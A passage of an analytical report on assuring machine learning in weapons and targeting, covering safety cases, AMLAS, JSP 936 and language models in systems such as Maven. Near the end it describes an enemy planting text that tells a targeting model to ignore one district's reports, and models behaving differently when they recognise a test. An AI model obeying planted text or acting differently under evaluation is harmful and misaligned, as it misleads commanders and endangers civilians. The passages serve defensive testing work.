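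According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that the draft focuses too much on the development process and too little on the deployed model. The agency wants evidence about the model itself, including its expected error, its sensitivity to small input changes, and whether the data cover the full range of valid inputs. This objection is sound and applies equally to the extra tasks proposed for MIL-STD-882E.

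The committee's presentation calls its approach "performance-based" and describes a deployed model as either correct and qualified, or incorrect and not qualified. A network that sometimes makes mistakes can be "correct" only in the sense that it meets its performance requirement, so somebody has to choose a defensible number for that requirement.

### From an allowed failure rate to a model requirement

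Pai, of NASA's Ames Research Center, derives such a number for an aircraft emergency braking system. While the aircraft taxis, a neural network checks camera images for No Entry signs. The system can brake by itself, but the example covers only its warning to the crew.

The pilot is still expected to see the signs, so the safety assessment rates a failed warning as minor. Civil guidance allows a minor failure once in 1,000 flight hours. A fault tree divides this allowance among the parts of the system that can fail, which limits missed signs to 4 in 10,000 flights. An aircraft encounters two signs per flight on average, so the limit is 2 in 10,000 for each taxi operation in which it encounters a sign.

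If the camera must detect a sign from 85 metres away, the network has about 1.2 seconds to recognise it. At the top taxi speed of 15.4 metres per second, the aircraft travels 46 metres if the pilot takes three seconds to react, and another 20 while braking, which leaves 19 metres for the network. The system examines 12 pictures and confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six.

It therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more pictures. If p is the chance of a miss in one picture, and the misses are independent, then:

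P(missed sign) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

Here C(12, i) is the number of ways i misses can fall among the 12 pictures. With p = 0.1, the first term is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or about 0.000047. The other five terms bring the total to 0.00005, or one missed sign in 20,000, which is a quarter of the limit. The total reaches the limit when p is about 0.124. Pai chooses 0.1 to leave a margin, so the network must find the sign in at least 90% of the pictures that contain one.

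An earlier analysis of the same system used a different approximation, so it allowed the network to miss 19% of pictures and required only five detections. That design would miss about 4 signs in 10,000 by the formula above, twice the limit.

Pai then works out how many test pictures are needed. If ε is the largest acceptable gap between the measured and true miss rates, and δ is the acceptable chance of a larger gap, the number of independent pictures must be at least:

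n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Pai sets ε at 0.012, half the distance between 0.1 and 0.124, and δ at one in 1,000. The formula then requires 26,393 pictures. A network that misses 10% of them probably has a true miss rate no higher than 11.2%, which is below 12.4%. Halving ε would quadruple the number of pictures. Pai acknowledges that the formula is pessimistic and that other methods may need fewer.

The weak point is the assumption that misses are independent from one picture to the next, as it was for video frames of a single vehicle. If glare hides the sign in one picture, it probably hides it in the rest. In the worst case, the network misses the sign in all 12 pictures or in none. A 10% miss rate per picture then means missing one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit.

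Pai accepts that real pictures are not independent. The independence assumption is used only to set the requirements, and testers must check the finished system against them with realistic data. The 90% figure is therefore a sensible target for developers, but a network can reach it and still miss far too many signs. Testers would need about 15,000 independent encounters with signs, with no missed warning, to show directly at 95% confidence that the system meets the original limit.

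### What changes when the product is a weapon

The method would help a munition's designers turn a limit on wrong attacks into a requirement on the network, but they would have to find the limit first. Civil aviation guidance provides a limit for each severity of failure, but Directive 3000.09 gives no figure.

The draft also excludes functions at levels A and B, which is where civil aviation normally places failures that could kill people. It therefore wouldn't cover a recogniser that could send a munition into a school bus. After seven years of work, the committee has agreed on initial guidance only for less dangerous functions. A weapons programme can't cite compliance with the draft as proof that its recogniser is safe enough to choose targets.

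Civil aviation engineers can also make assumptions that fail in war. Pai assumes that nothing else near the taxiway looks like a No Entry sign and that nobody has tampered with the images. Airports use standard signs and want pilots to see them, but an army hides its tanks and may build decoys. The mix of inputs can change within days in war. An aircraft on a taxiway can stop and leave the decision to its pilot, which a munition in flight can't do.

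A deeper difference concerns the purpose of the product. A civil safety assessment treats any injury as a failure. A weapon is supposed to destroy some vehicles and spare others, so its designers have to limit two errors that pull against each other. Assume that the munition's network recognises a tank in 90% of frames but also mistakes a certain lorry for one in 20%. Its designers can decide how many of 12 frames must agree before it attacks. With independent frames, the result would be:

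| Frames that must agree | Chance of missing the tank | Chance of attacking the lorry |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 12 | 0.005% | 1.9% |
| 9 of 12 | 2.6% | 0.006% |

For the braking example, Pai sets the threshold by looking only at missed signs and leaves false alarms for later work. The munition's designers have to consider both errors together, because raising the threshold protects the lorry's driver but leaves more tanks free to fire on friendly troops. A safety formula can show this trade-off, but commanders and lawyers have to decide what is acceptable. Real frames are also not independent, so both errors could be much more common than the table shows.

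### What is still worth borrowing

The requirements for data and operating conditions remain useful despite these differences. They don't depend on a friendly environment, and knowing which conditions a network's training covered matters more when there is an enemy. If the developers of the Air Force's missile recogniser had included viewing angles in a written description of its operating conditions, the nearly overhead sensor would have stood out as a new condition before anyone relied on the recogniser's answers.

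Records of data and training would also fill the gap that MIL-STD-882E can leave in weapons contracts. The comparison between the trained and deployed models applies to munitions almost unchanged, because a munition's small computer raises the same problem as an aircraft's. EASA suggests that regulators also ask what a system should not be used for. For the munition, the answer might be "roads used by evacuating civilians". That answer belongs in the commander's instructions as well as the engineering file.

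Manufacturers can object that this work costs too much. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter makers and Collins Aerospace, warn that separate American and European approvals could make machine learning uneconomic. They have a commercial interest in simpler approval, but the concern is reasonable. It is mainly about duplicated work, much of which a defence ministry would avoid by approving its own weapon. The ministry could also follow EASA's principle of matching effort to risk, and demand less for a network that schedules maintenance than for one that selects targets.

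Delay is a stronger objection. The civil committee can publish a year late without military consequences. But if an enemy starts covering its tanks with nets, a recogniser awaiting approval may be useless by the time it is released, and soldiers may die for lack of a working weapon. Armed forces therefore need a faster way to approve updates than civil aviation has.

They can shorten the queue and still keep the documents. A team updating the munition could add tanks under netting to the written domain, train a new version, and rerun the old tests overnight to check whether it mistakes more tractors for tanks. Collecting enough independent pictures of netted tanks, and of civilian vehicles under similar covers, would take longer. Until the team has these pictures, commanders could keep the new version away from places where civilians also cover their vehicles.

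## Safety arguments for machine learning in British defence

Most of the standards described so far give developers a list of tasks or objectives to complete. British defence relies more on the safety case, in which a developer argues, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A reviewer can reject the case even if the developer has finished every planned task.

A developer might test a munition's image recogniser on 10,000 pictures and record a low error rate. That would complete a testing task, but in a safety case the developer must also explain why those pictures represent the place where soldiers will use the munition. A reviewer who notices that the pictures were all taken in summer can dispute the conclusion.

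The framework comes from two British standards, Defence Standard 00-056, which covers the safety of a whole system, and Defence Standard 00-055, which covers its software and other programmable parts. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) adopts the 00-056 definition of a safety case as a "structured argument, supported by a body of ...". The argument has to suit a stated use and environment. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), 00-056 defines "safe" as freedom from "unacceptable or intolerable levels of harm". Applying that definition requires someone to decide how much harm is acceptable.

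### Joint Service Publication 936

*Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, better known as JSP 936, binds ministry staff who develop, buy or use AI, whether for target recognition or personnel work. It keeps the two standards in force and adds requirements for AI. The cover note calls it an "aiming point" because many of the tools needed to comply are still in development.

People remain accountable for what an AI system does. Each of the Ministry of Defence's main budget-holding organisations must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. Each organisation's board must also send the ministry's second permanent secretary, a top civil servant, a yearly statement of ethical assurance with auditable evidence.

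A project's risk rating determines who must approve it. An organisation can approve its own minor and moderate risks, while major risks go to defence-wide committees. Severe and critical risks go to the second permanent secretary or, exceptionally, to ministers. The rating depends on residual risk, which is the risk that remains if every safeguard works as intended. This is a weakness, because an overconfident safety argument lowers the rating, and less senior officials then examine it. If the munition's team assumes that operators will catch nearly every wrong target, the project may never reach the officials best placed to question that assumption.

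The required evidence includes much of what was missing in earlier sections. Teams must define the operational design domain, test the system across it and at its edges, and show that the system behaves safely when inputs fall outside it. They must keep separate data for training, testing and independent verification, and record where the data came from. The Ministry of Defence accepts that traceability is often lost between a high-level requirement and the detailed ones below it. Developers must instead show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of that high-level requirement. The ministry sets no maximum error rate, but developers may be able to argue that the AI is no riskier than whatever it replaces.

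The Ministry of Defence pays special attention to AI in "kinetic effects", which include attacks with weapons. Such projects go to its AI policy unit if their ethical risk is rated high enough. The ministry has no list of forbidden weapons because it considers that compliance depends on how a system does something, not on what it does. The main condition is meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement", which does not specify whether a person must approve each attack. Two firmer rules are that teams must not adopt AI where gaps in assurance create too much risk, and that they must safely halt a system that is causing severe harm.

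Outsiders cannot easily judge how strictly the ministry applies these rules to weapons. Part 2 of JSP 936, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page from a research project with the ministry's science laboratory. The Defence AI Centre has published a handbook for practitioners, which the law firm Burges Salmon considers important in indicating what evidence suppliers will need.

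### The six stages of AMLAS

Under JSP 936, developers construct the safety argument themselves. AMLAS, a method from the University of York, provides a template with six stages, each of which produces part of the safety case.

| Stage | What the developer must show | Example for the munition |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Which safety requirements the learned component has to meet | The recogniser must not select civilian vehicles |
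| 2. Requirements | How these become measurable targets for performance and robustness | It wrongly selects at most 1 in 100 civilian vehicles, from any side and in any daylight |
| 3. Data | The data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Pictures from the munition's own type of camera include buses and ambulances |
| 4. Learning | The choice of model and training method was sound, and the model passes internal tests | A log explains why the team set the threshold at 0.5 |
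| 5. Verification | The model meets each requirement on data its developers never saw | A separate team tests it on vehicles from another region |
| 6. Deployment | The model works inside the whole system, which can cope with its errors | Crews fly the munition on a range, and it aborts if the light becomes too poor |

The acceptable level of risk is set in the wider safety work before scoping begins, so the munition's designers can't use AMLAS to decide whether one wrong selection in 100 is good enough. Scoping should also account for the people who check the component's output and for their automation bias.

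Accurate data depend on accurate labels, and experts may disagree about how to label an example. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye disease in which a model made 30% fewer errors after specialists resolved their disagreements over labels instead of taking a majority vote. People labelling half-hidden vehicles could also disagree.

At the verification stage, developers can use tests, formal proof or both. If they use a proof, they must explain what it means in real conditions. At deployment, they list the errors they expect and explain how the rest of the system will respond. A failure at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one, for example to collect more pictures in bright sunlight.

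AMLAS was written mainly for supervised learning. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning.

### A short argument for the example munition

Suppose the munition proposes targets and an operator must approve each attack. The top claim is that, in daylight over farmland, the system attacks no more than one in 1,000 of the civilian vehicles it examines.

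| Supporting claim | Evidence | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The recogniser wrongly selects at most 1 in 100 civilian vehicles | No errors on 300 independent civilian vehicles | The test omits a common local lorry |
| Operators reject at least 9 in 10 wrong selections | Crews reject all 29 errors staged in a test | The staged errors are easier to spot than real ones |
| Conditions in use match those in the tests | A light sensor and geofence block other uses | Refugees start driving through the farmland |

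If all three claims hold, the rate of wrong attacks is at most 1/100 × 1/10, or 1/1,000. Each of the two tests gives 95% confidence, but together they guarantee only 90% confidence in the combined figure.

The weakest part of the safety argument is the claim that operators will catch the network's mistakes. Operators see the target through the same camera as the network, so a lorry that looks like a troop carrier in haze may fool both. If testers stage errors with clear pictures of buses, operators will probably reject them all, but the network may never make such obvious mistakes. If operators catch only half of the network's real mistakes, the system could attack one civilian vehicle in 200, which is five times the limit.

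The team could improve the test by running the network on many more pictures and showing crews the ones it gets wrong. Giving operators a second source of information, such as a report from nearby troops, would improve the design.

### A complete case for an emergency brake

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a full AMLAS safety case for SMIRK, a system that brakes a car to avoid hitting a pedestrian. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, under deliberately easy conditions, with a rural road, clear daytime weather, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Even so, the case needed 34 items of evidence and argument.

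When radar detects something on a collision course, a neural network checks whether the camera shows a pedestrian. A second network, part of what the team calls a safety cage, rejects pictures that look different from the training data. Engineers who had no part in developing the model tested it on 208,884 new pictures.

| Requirement | Recogniser alone | With the safety cage |
|---|---|---|
| Detect at least 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres | 96.1% | 94.4% |
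| Miss no more than 7% within 50 metres | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| No more than 0.1 false detections per 100 pictures within 80 metres | 0.21 | 0.015 |

The recogniser alone failed the third requirement. The safety cage corrected this, but it also rejected real pedestrians, so misses within 50 metres rose almost eighteenfold. The overall results still met all three limits.

Those overall results don't show a large difference between men and women. With about 69,000 pictures in each group, the safety cage raised the number of missed men from 54 to 2,600 and missed women from 74 to 87. All the extra misses were within 50 metres. If men made up a third of the pictures at that range, as they did of the whole set, the system missed about 8% of them, above the 7% limit. Borg and colleagues published a separate check for children, whom they considered the most difficult group, and the system met the limits.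 A reviewer of the munition should ask for the same check on every type of civilian vehicle, including those that seem easy.

The team then tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, chosen from 2,430 combinations so that every pair of conditions appeared at least once. SMIRK braked every time but hit the pedestrian twice. In one collision, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards the car. The recogniser recognised the pedestrian, but the car had no room to stop and was still travelling at almost its full speed of 16 metres per second when it hit them.

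SMIRK's evidence on false alarms is less convincing. The objects it had to ignore were simple shapes such as cones and pyramids, and the same simulator produced both the training and verification images. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that simulation particularly limits the value of such negative examples, and they warn against using SMIRK in a real vehicle. They also left out deliberate attacks, which a weapon's safety case has to cover. The other recent applications listed in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) are also driving systems, not weapons.

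### An American proposal

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar approach for the Pentagon. The framework would work alongside MIL-STD-882E and use the results of the standard's tasks as evidence. The top-level claim for every system would be that it will achieve its goals within a defined scope without unacceptable risk.

Developers would first break the overall safety claim into narrower claims and agree how reviewers will judge them. They would then test the system and fix problems until the people responsible accept the safety case. Once the system is in service, they would monitor it and keep the case up to date.

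The main advantage of a single safety argument is that it would connect reviews that separate offices now carry out. Kapusta and colleagues describe security testers who look only for familiar software flaws and a safety board that checks only a robot's mechanical parts. Both might approve the robot, even though a printed pattern could deceive its camera and cause a dangerous manoeuvre.

The proposal is still an outline. It sets no acceptable level of risk, does not assign responsibility for each step and has no worked example. A weapons programme would have to decide who can reject a case, and whether that person has enough time and information to do so.

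### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister who led an independent review, concluded in 2009 that escaped fuel had most probably ignited on a pipe carrying very hot air.

The Nimrod already had a safety case, which BAE Systems and the ministry had prepared between 2001 and 2005. Haddon-Cave found that the safety case should have revealed the danger but had become a paper exercise. Many of those involved assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for more than 30 years. BAE Systems had left over 40% of the hazards open and over 30% unclassified, and the review found that the company had not told the ministry how much work remained. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the sign-off without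 properly checking the work.

A team working on a learned component could easily make the same mistake. If it starts by assuming the munition is safe, it can fill a report with thousands of correctly classified pictures and never look for the vehicles the recogniser misclassifies.

*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), which draws on workshops in a German project, reports that it is difficult to set objective criteria that would lead different auditors to the same result when judging a safety case. Auditors need to understand both safety engineering and data science, and suppliers may want to conceal parts of the argument that contain trade secrets. Checking whether someone has completed a list of tasks is easier, but a completed list does not show how often a recogniser is wrong.

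### Independent challenge, stated doubts and confidence

Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, writing them in-house and renaming them "risk cases", so that their authors would concentrate on what could go wrong.

Independent challenge is the most obvious remedy. Under AMLAS, verifiers should be more independent for more critical models, and for the most critical they should work for a separate organisation. But Nimrod had an independent adviser too, so independence is not enough. A challenger also needs access to the data, enough expertise to find faults in it and the authority to delay approval. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) recommends that the ministry improve its ability to judge suppliers' AI and help grow a trusted market for outside assurance. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner,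 Knack and colleagues, 2026) also focuses on that market.

Safety case authors can also be required to state their doubts. In Assurance 2.0, the approach behind *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), a specific reason why a claim may be false is called a "defeater". The author must answer each defeater or openly accept the remaining risk. If a safety case contains none, its authors probably haven't looked hard enough. The last column of the munition's table is a short list of defeaters.

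Reviewers can then estimate how much the doubts matter. Suppose they think there is a 90% chance that the munition's argument is sound. If it is, the system attacks one in 1,000 civilian vehicles, and if it isn't, the system attacks one in 20. The expected rate is:

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0059

This is almost six times the claimed rate. If more testing halved the first figure to one in 2,000, the result would fall only to 0.0055. Reducing the 10% doubt to 5% would lower it to about 0.0035, so the team should work on the weak claim about operators first. Because the 90% is a judgement rather than a measurement, the calculation is better for setting priorities than for predicting how many people the weapon will harm.

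### Keeping the argument valid after an update

A safety case applies to a particular version of a system. Under JSP 936, teams must test both existing and new behaviour after an update. AMLAS requires developers to repeat the deployment stage for each new version. Kapusta and colleagues call for reassessment at regular intervals, after major changes and whenever someone identifies a possible unexpected risk.

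The written argument helps the team work out which evidence no longer applies after a change. If the team retrains the munition's recogniser to find tanks under netting, for example, the recogniser's old test results are no longer valid. The team must also repeat the operator test, because the new network may make different mistakes that crews find harder to spot. The evidence for the light sensor and geofence still applies if nobody has changed them.

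Weekly updates make testing much more demanding. A recogniser that is only just over the error limit has about a 5% chance of passing the munition's 300-vehicle test. If all 52 versions in a year were that bad, and each faced a new set of vehicles, the chance of approving at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%. To reduce that chance to 5%, the team would need about 690 independent civilian vehicles for each test, again without an error. It could reuse the same vehicles every week, but developers would gradually learn what passes, even if they never saw the pictures.

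AMLAS is less helpful here because it concentrates on development. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* notes that AMLAS supports monitoring after deployment but does not fully address systems that learn or adapt in use. One alternative is a dynamic safety case, updated with information from operations. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) cites research on such cases.

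A dynamic safety case for the munition might assume that one vehicle in ten is civilian and suspend approval if recent footage shows that half are. Updating the error rate would be harder, because the munition destroys itself in the attack and its operators may never find out what it hit if the target was behind enemy lines.

*Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, describes a "lifecycle paradox". Armed forces buy equipment over decades, but its software and AI models may need to change within days or hours. The paper proposes a continuous cycle of design, simulation, deployment and monitoring, with assurance throughout, using methods from industries such as car manufacturing. Many of these methods have not been tested against an enemy. It calls for demonstrations of incremental certification between 2027 and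 2029, and for trials of the full cycle under realistic conditions by 2030.

Incremental certification usually means that reviewers re-examine only what an update affects. This could save the munition's team from repeating work on the fuze, airframe and geofence every week. It would save much less work on the recogniser, because retraining it on tanks can change how it classifies tractors. If the team can't collect enough new evidence in a week, it should release updates less often and keep the previous version in service wherever its safety case still holds.

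## General-purpose language models in targeting and command

The example munition's recogniser does one job, so its developers can collect pictures of vehicles, test it on them and use the results as evidence of how well it works. A large language model is much harder to judge this way because customers use it for many different tasks, from drafting emails to summarising intelligence. It is a neural network that a company trains on enormous amounts of text, and often images. Armed forces already use such models in software that helps staff choose targets, but the Pentagon's test manual for AI-enabled systems still excludes generative AI.

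### Uses in the field and plans

The best-documented case is Palantir's Maven Smart System, the US military's main targeting software. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that image-recognition models label possible targets in satellite and drone footage, and staff review the labels. Language models let staff ask questions in ordinary English, search documents and look for patterns across thousands of detections. Anthropic's Claude supplied these functions when the war with Iran began in February 2026.

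Accounts differ on how close Claude came to choosing targets. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* cites a Washington Post report that the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. Olson's *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Claude for "target identification", among other tasks. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) argues that Claude is an interface that helps Maven's other parts work together and does not itself recommend targets. The first and last accounts are compatible if "the system" means Maven as a whole. Even an interface can affect a strike, because a summary that leaves out a nearby school may change a commander's decision.

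Cameron Stanley, then the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told Congress in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that Maven and a related data platform had enabled US forces to strike about 13,000 targets within weeks. He credited the software as a whole, so the figure doesn't show how many strikes involved a language model.

Other uses are further from the final decision. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) cites reports that Israeli forces used general-purpose models to transcribe and translate intercepted conversations in Gaza, despite the models' poor accuracy in Arabic. *Anthropic Says Iran-Linked Actor Used Claude to Compile U.S. Navy Targeting Data* (Schuler, 2026) reports that Anthropic stopped an Iran-linked user who had tracked American naval forces with Claude. A general-purpose model can therefore become part of a targeting process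 without its developer's approval.

In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which uses AI agents to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and offer commanders options within seconds. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, uses a tool such as a database, and then chooses the next action based on the result. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* promises "rigorous testing" and says the network does not select or strike targets autonomously. The announcement describes many of the benefits in the future tense and includes no test results.

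### What a standard loses

An officer might ask a language model to read 200 reports and suggest areas where the example munition would find armoured vehicles but few civilians. To test the model for this use, testers would need to represent every question an officer might ask and every kind of report the model might read, which is harder than defining a set of vehicles and viewing conditions for testing the recogniser.

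The British safety-case method requires a review of the training data, which the buyer can't do unless the supplier opens its records. The model may have learned an outdated description of a town, or text that an enemy planted. Khlaaf and Myers West warn that using commercial models gives attackers new ways to alter data and model parameters.

The wording of a question can also change a model's answer. "Which areas are clear of civilians?" and "What evidence is there of civilians in these areas?" may produce different lists from the same reports. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that answers to an identical question can vary substantially between runs, even under settings that users expect to remove randomness. Testers should therefore ask each question several times and in several wordings,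 and report both the average accuracy and how often all the answers to a question are right.

A supplier's update or a change of supplier can make those results obsolete. The Pentagon was preparing for a change of supplier in September, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). A replacement model may score better on average but misinterpret reports that the old one interpreted correctly. An agent's behaviour can also change while the model stays the same, if staff revise its instructions, connect a new database or let it keep memories from earlier tasks.

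Giving a model tools adds another danger, because it can mistake text it retrieves for an instruction. An enemy might plant a message telling the model to ignore reports from one district. The message is ordinary text, so it could pass every format check. If the model can only write a summary, an officer may notice the missing district, but if it can also assign munitions, it may do so using incomplete information before anyone reads the summary.

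### Small errors over many steps

Suppose an agent needs 50 steps to prepare the list of areas and gets each step right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, nobody corrects them and any one spoils the result, the chance of success is:

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605

The task therefore fails about 40% of the time, although each step looks reliable.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
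|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 60% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

An agent's errors are rarely independent, since each step uses the results of earlier ones. If one misread map reference spoils every later step, the errors cluster in a few tasks. An agent that gets 99% of single steps right could complete anywhere from 50% of 50-step tasks, if no task contains two errors, to 99%, if all the errors fall in the same 1% of tasks. Testers therefore have to run whole tasks. About 60 independent tasks without a failure would support a failure rate below 5% at 95% confidence.

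If a check catches nine out of ten wrong steps and the agent repairs them before continuing, reliability per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, and a 50-step task succeeds about 95% of the time. But a second copy of the same model is a poor checker because it may miss the same errors, just as two recognisers trained on the same pictures may both accept the same bus as a target.

### Testing agents in command and control

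Richard and colleagues examined whether existing test methods work for AI agents in command and control, the work of directing forces and adjusting plans. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 public documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen experts. They found that the practices rest on eight assumptions and that agents weaken all of them. For example, the practices assume that testers can specify a system's inputs, that its behaviour is repeatable and that its objective stays fixed.

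One example is an agent that reallocates military units. It proposes moving a maintenance unit between support areas, which is routine. It also proposes moving the unit that protects the main attack an hour before the attack begins, which leaves the attacking force exposed. A conventional tester might put both moves in the category "unit reassignment" and test only one. The tester can't determine which combinations of moves are dangerous just from knowing which units and databases the agent can use.

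The paper proposes ten claims that testers should try to support.

| What testers would need to show | Possible evidence | What is lacking |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is fit for a limited role | Scenarios sampled from stated conditions | A way to describe contested operations fully in advance |
| Its steps are sound, as well as its answer | Records of its reasoning and tool use | An automated judge that works well on every kind of task |
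| Rules stop dangerous actions | Code that checks actions before they take effect | A precise version of a mission goal written in ordinary language |
| Real changes stand out from random variation | Repeated runs from the same starting memory | Protection against averages that hide local instability |
| Testers can find what caused a change | Logs, replays and altered memories | Records of where each memory came from |
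| Corrections reach every affected part in time | Tests of deletion and rollback | Repairs fast enough to prevent earlier harm |
| Results for single agents hold for a team | Tests of the team in different arrangements | A common public method for attacking whole teams |
| Testers can examine messages between agents | Deliberately distorted messages | Mature formats for handing over tasks |
| Testers can trace errors through the team | Faults planted at handovers | Checks that catch plausible but false messages |
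| Testers can detect unexpected group behaviour | Monitoring during tests and in service | Validated thresholds for raising an alarm |

An agent can reach an acceptable answer through an unsafe action, so testers need to check its steps as well as its answer. They can ask another language model to judge the record of those steps, but that judge needs testing too. In research cited by Richard and colleagues, changing an agent's written reasoning while leaving its actions unchanged raised the judge's false positive rate by up to 90%. They therefore consider model judges better suited to exploring problems than to certifying a system.

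Teams of agents can fail even when each member passes its own tests. For example, three agents might plan supplies, strikes and surveillance, each assuming a different timetable, and the conflict would appear only when a fourth combined the plans. The paper also cites an experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time by combining two models, although each complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone.

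Richard and colleagues conclude that testers may be able to support narrow claims about an agent system, but not the broad claim that it is reliable. Evidence should expire, and the decision to field a system should stay open while monitoring continues. For the munition, a team might approve an agent to summarise reports from one region for 30 days, but not to assign weapons.

These weaknesses are inferred from published methods, not from tests of a military agent, and classified programmes may have better methods. More importantly, the ten claims mostly leave out whether people can supervise the agents. Agent Network's main safeguard is that commanders make every decision, but automation bias made a similar safeguard unreliable in Patriot. Testers still need to measure how often commanders reject wrong options when agents supply new ones every few seconds.

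There are still few direct experiments on military decision tasks. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and Zhang, 2026) tested language models on the law of war, the rules of engagement and American military ethics rules, and found "critical gaps". It measured accuracy and refusal. Both matter because a model that refuses every question about an attack would avoid giving unlawful advice but be useless to a military lawyer. The test can reveal ignorance of the rules, but an agent that knows the rules may still apply them to the wrong location. Models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, which makes good results weaker evidence of how they will behave in use.

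### Whether targeting software is a weapon

In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that software directing munitions can meet the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon just as a drone can, and that Directive 3000.09 should say so explicitly. They want faster development of autonomous weapons and better evaluation of how they perform and fail.

Their proposal is ambiguous. The formal definition covers an agent that needs no further human intervention, which would exclude Maven if a person approves every target. But they also say it would cover any military agent whose actions can lead to death or destruction, which could include a program that only translates an intercepted message. A design standard can avoid some of this difficulty if it is based on the hazard. MIL-STD-882E already calls for safety work on software that informs critical decisions, whether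 or not anyone considers it a weapon.

The strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, on the first day of the war shows why the wider targeting chain matters. Defense One puts the death toll at 175, while *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives 156 civilians, including 120 children. Defense One, citing The New York Times, reports that the building was once part of a neighbouring military base but had been fenced off from it by 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, and the published accounts do not establish that a language model caused the error.

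A perfectly accurate missile would still have hit the school, and a perfectly accurate summary of the old record would still have called it a military building. Designers could put a rule in ordinary code between the software and the strike order:

```
if newest_site_image_age > 30 days:
    block the target
if site is on no_strike_list:
    block the target
if no named officer has approved:
    block the target
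```

The 30-day limit is invented, but a rule like this would force someone to obtain a recent image. The no-strike list might not help if its compilers relied on the same old record, and the officer's approval might not help unless the officer examined the new image. These are the same independence problems as in the fuze and the Patriot battery, but here they occur in a chain of databases and offices.

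### Speed, safety thresholds and who judges them

Defence officials emphasise speed and scale. Stanley reports that the software cut the time needed to coordinate targeting in the Middle East from weeks to hours. CSIS's account of Maven cites an exercise in which about 20 people using it matched the performance of a 2003 Iraq war targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff. These are large benefits, and staff could spend some of the saved time checking for civilians. But the exercise result concerns productivity, and neither figure measures how often the software proposes a wrong target.

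Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI could speed up errors caused by unchallenged assumptions. Lewis thinks the most important step is checking the results afterwards. Without that check, a commander can't know whether a faster system is also better.

Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, argue that general-purpose models fall well short of the standards for safety-critical systems. They cite safety integrity levels, which set how often a protective function may fail when needed. The lowest level allows failure in 1% to 10% of cases, and the highest in 0.001% to 0.01%. The comparison is useful, though a targeting agent is not exactly a protective function. If any error fails the task and errors are independent, an agent that takes 50 steps would need about 99.8% reliability per step to stay within the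 lowest level's 10% limit. To stay within the highest level's 0.01% limit, it could make only about one error in 500,000 steps.

They also object to general benchmarks, because a model's scores on puzzles can't establish that it is fit to rank targets. Regulators likewise don't approve an aircraft because a different kind of vehicle performed well. This argument is persuasive and doesn't depend on the accuracy of the older models they discuss. They are less convincing when they reject human performance as a threshold for work people already do, provided testers also look for errors people would not make.

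In February 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon had a contract dispute over who should judge reliability. According to CSIS, Anthropic refused terms that included allowing "any lawful use" of Claude and dropping its restriction on fully autonomous lethal weapons. Defense One notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, stressed reliability in decisions to use lethal force. The Pentagon rejected the restrictions and labelled the company a supply chain risk, a label Anthropic challenged in court. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) reports that a June presidential memorandum ordered agencies to end contracts with companies that try to restrict government use, with limited waivers.

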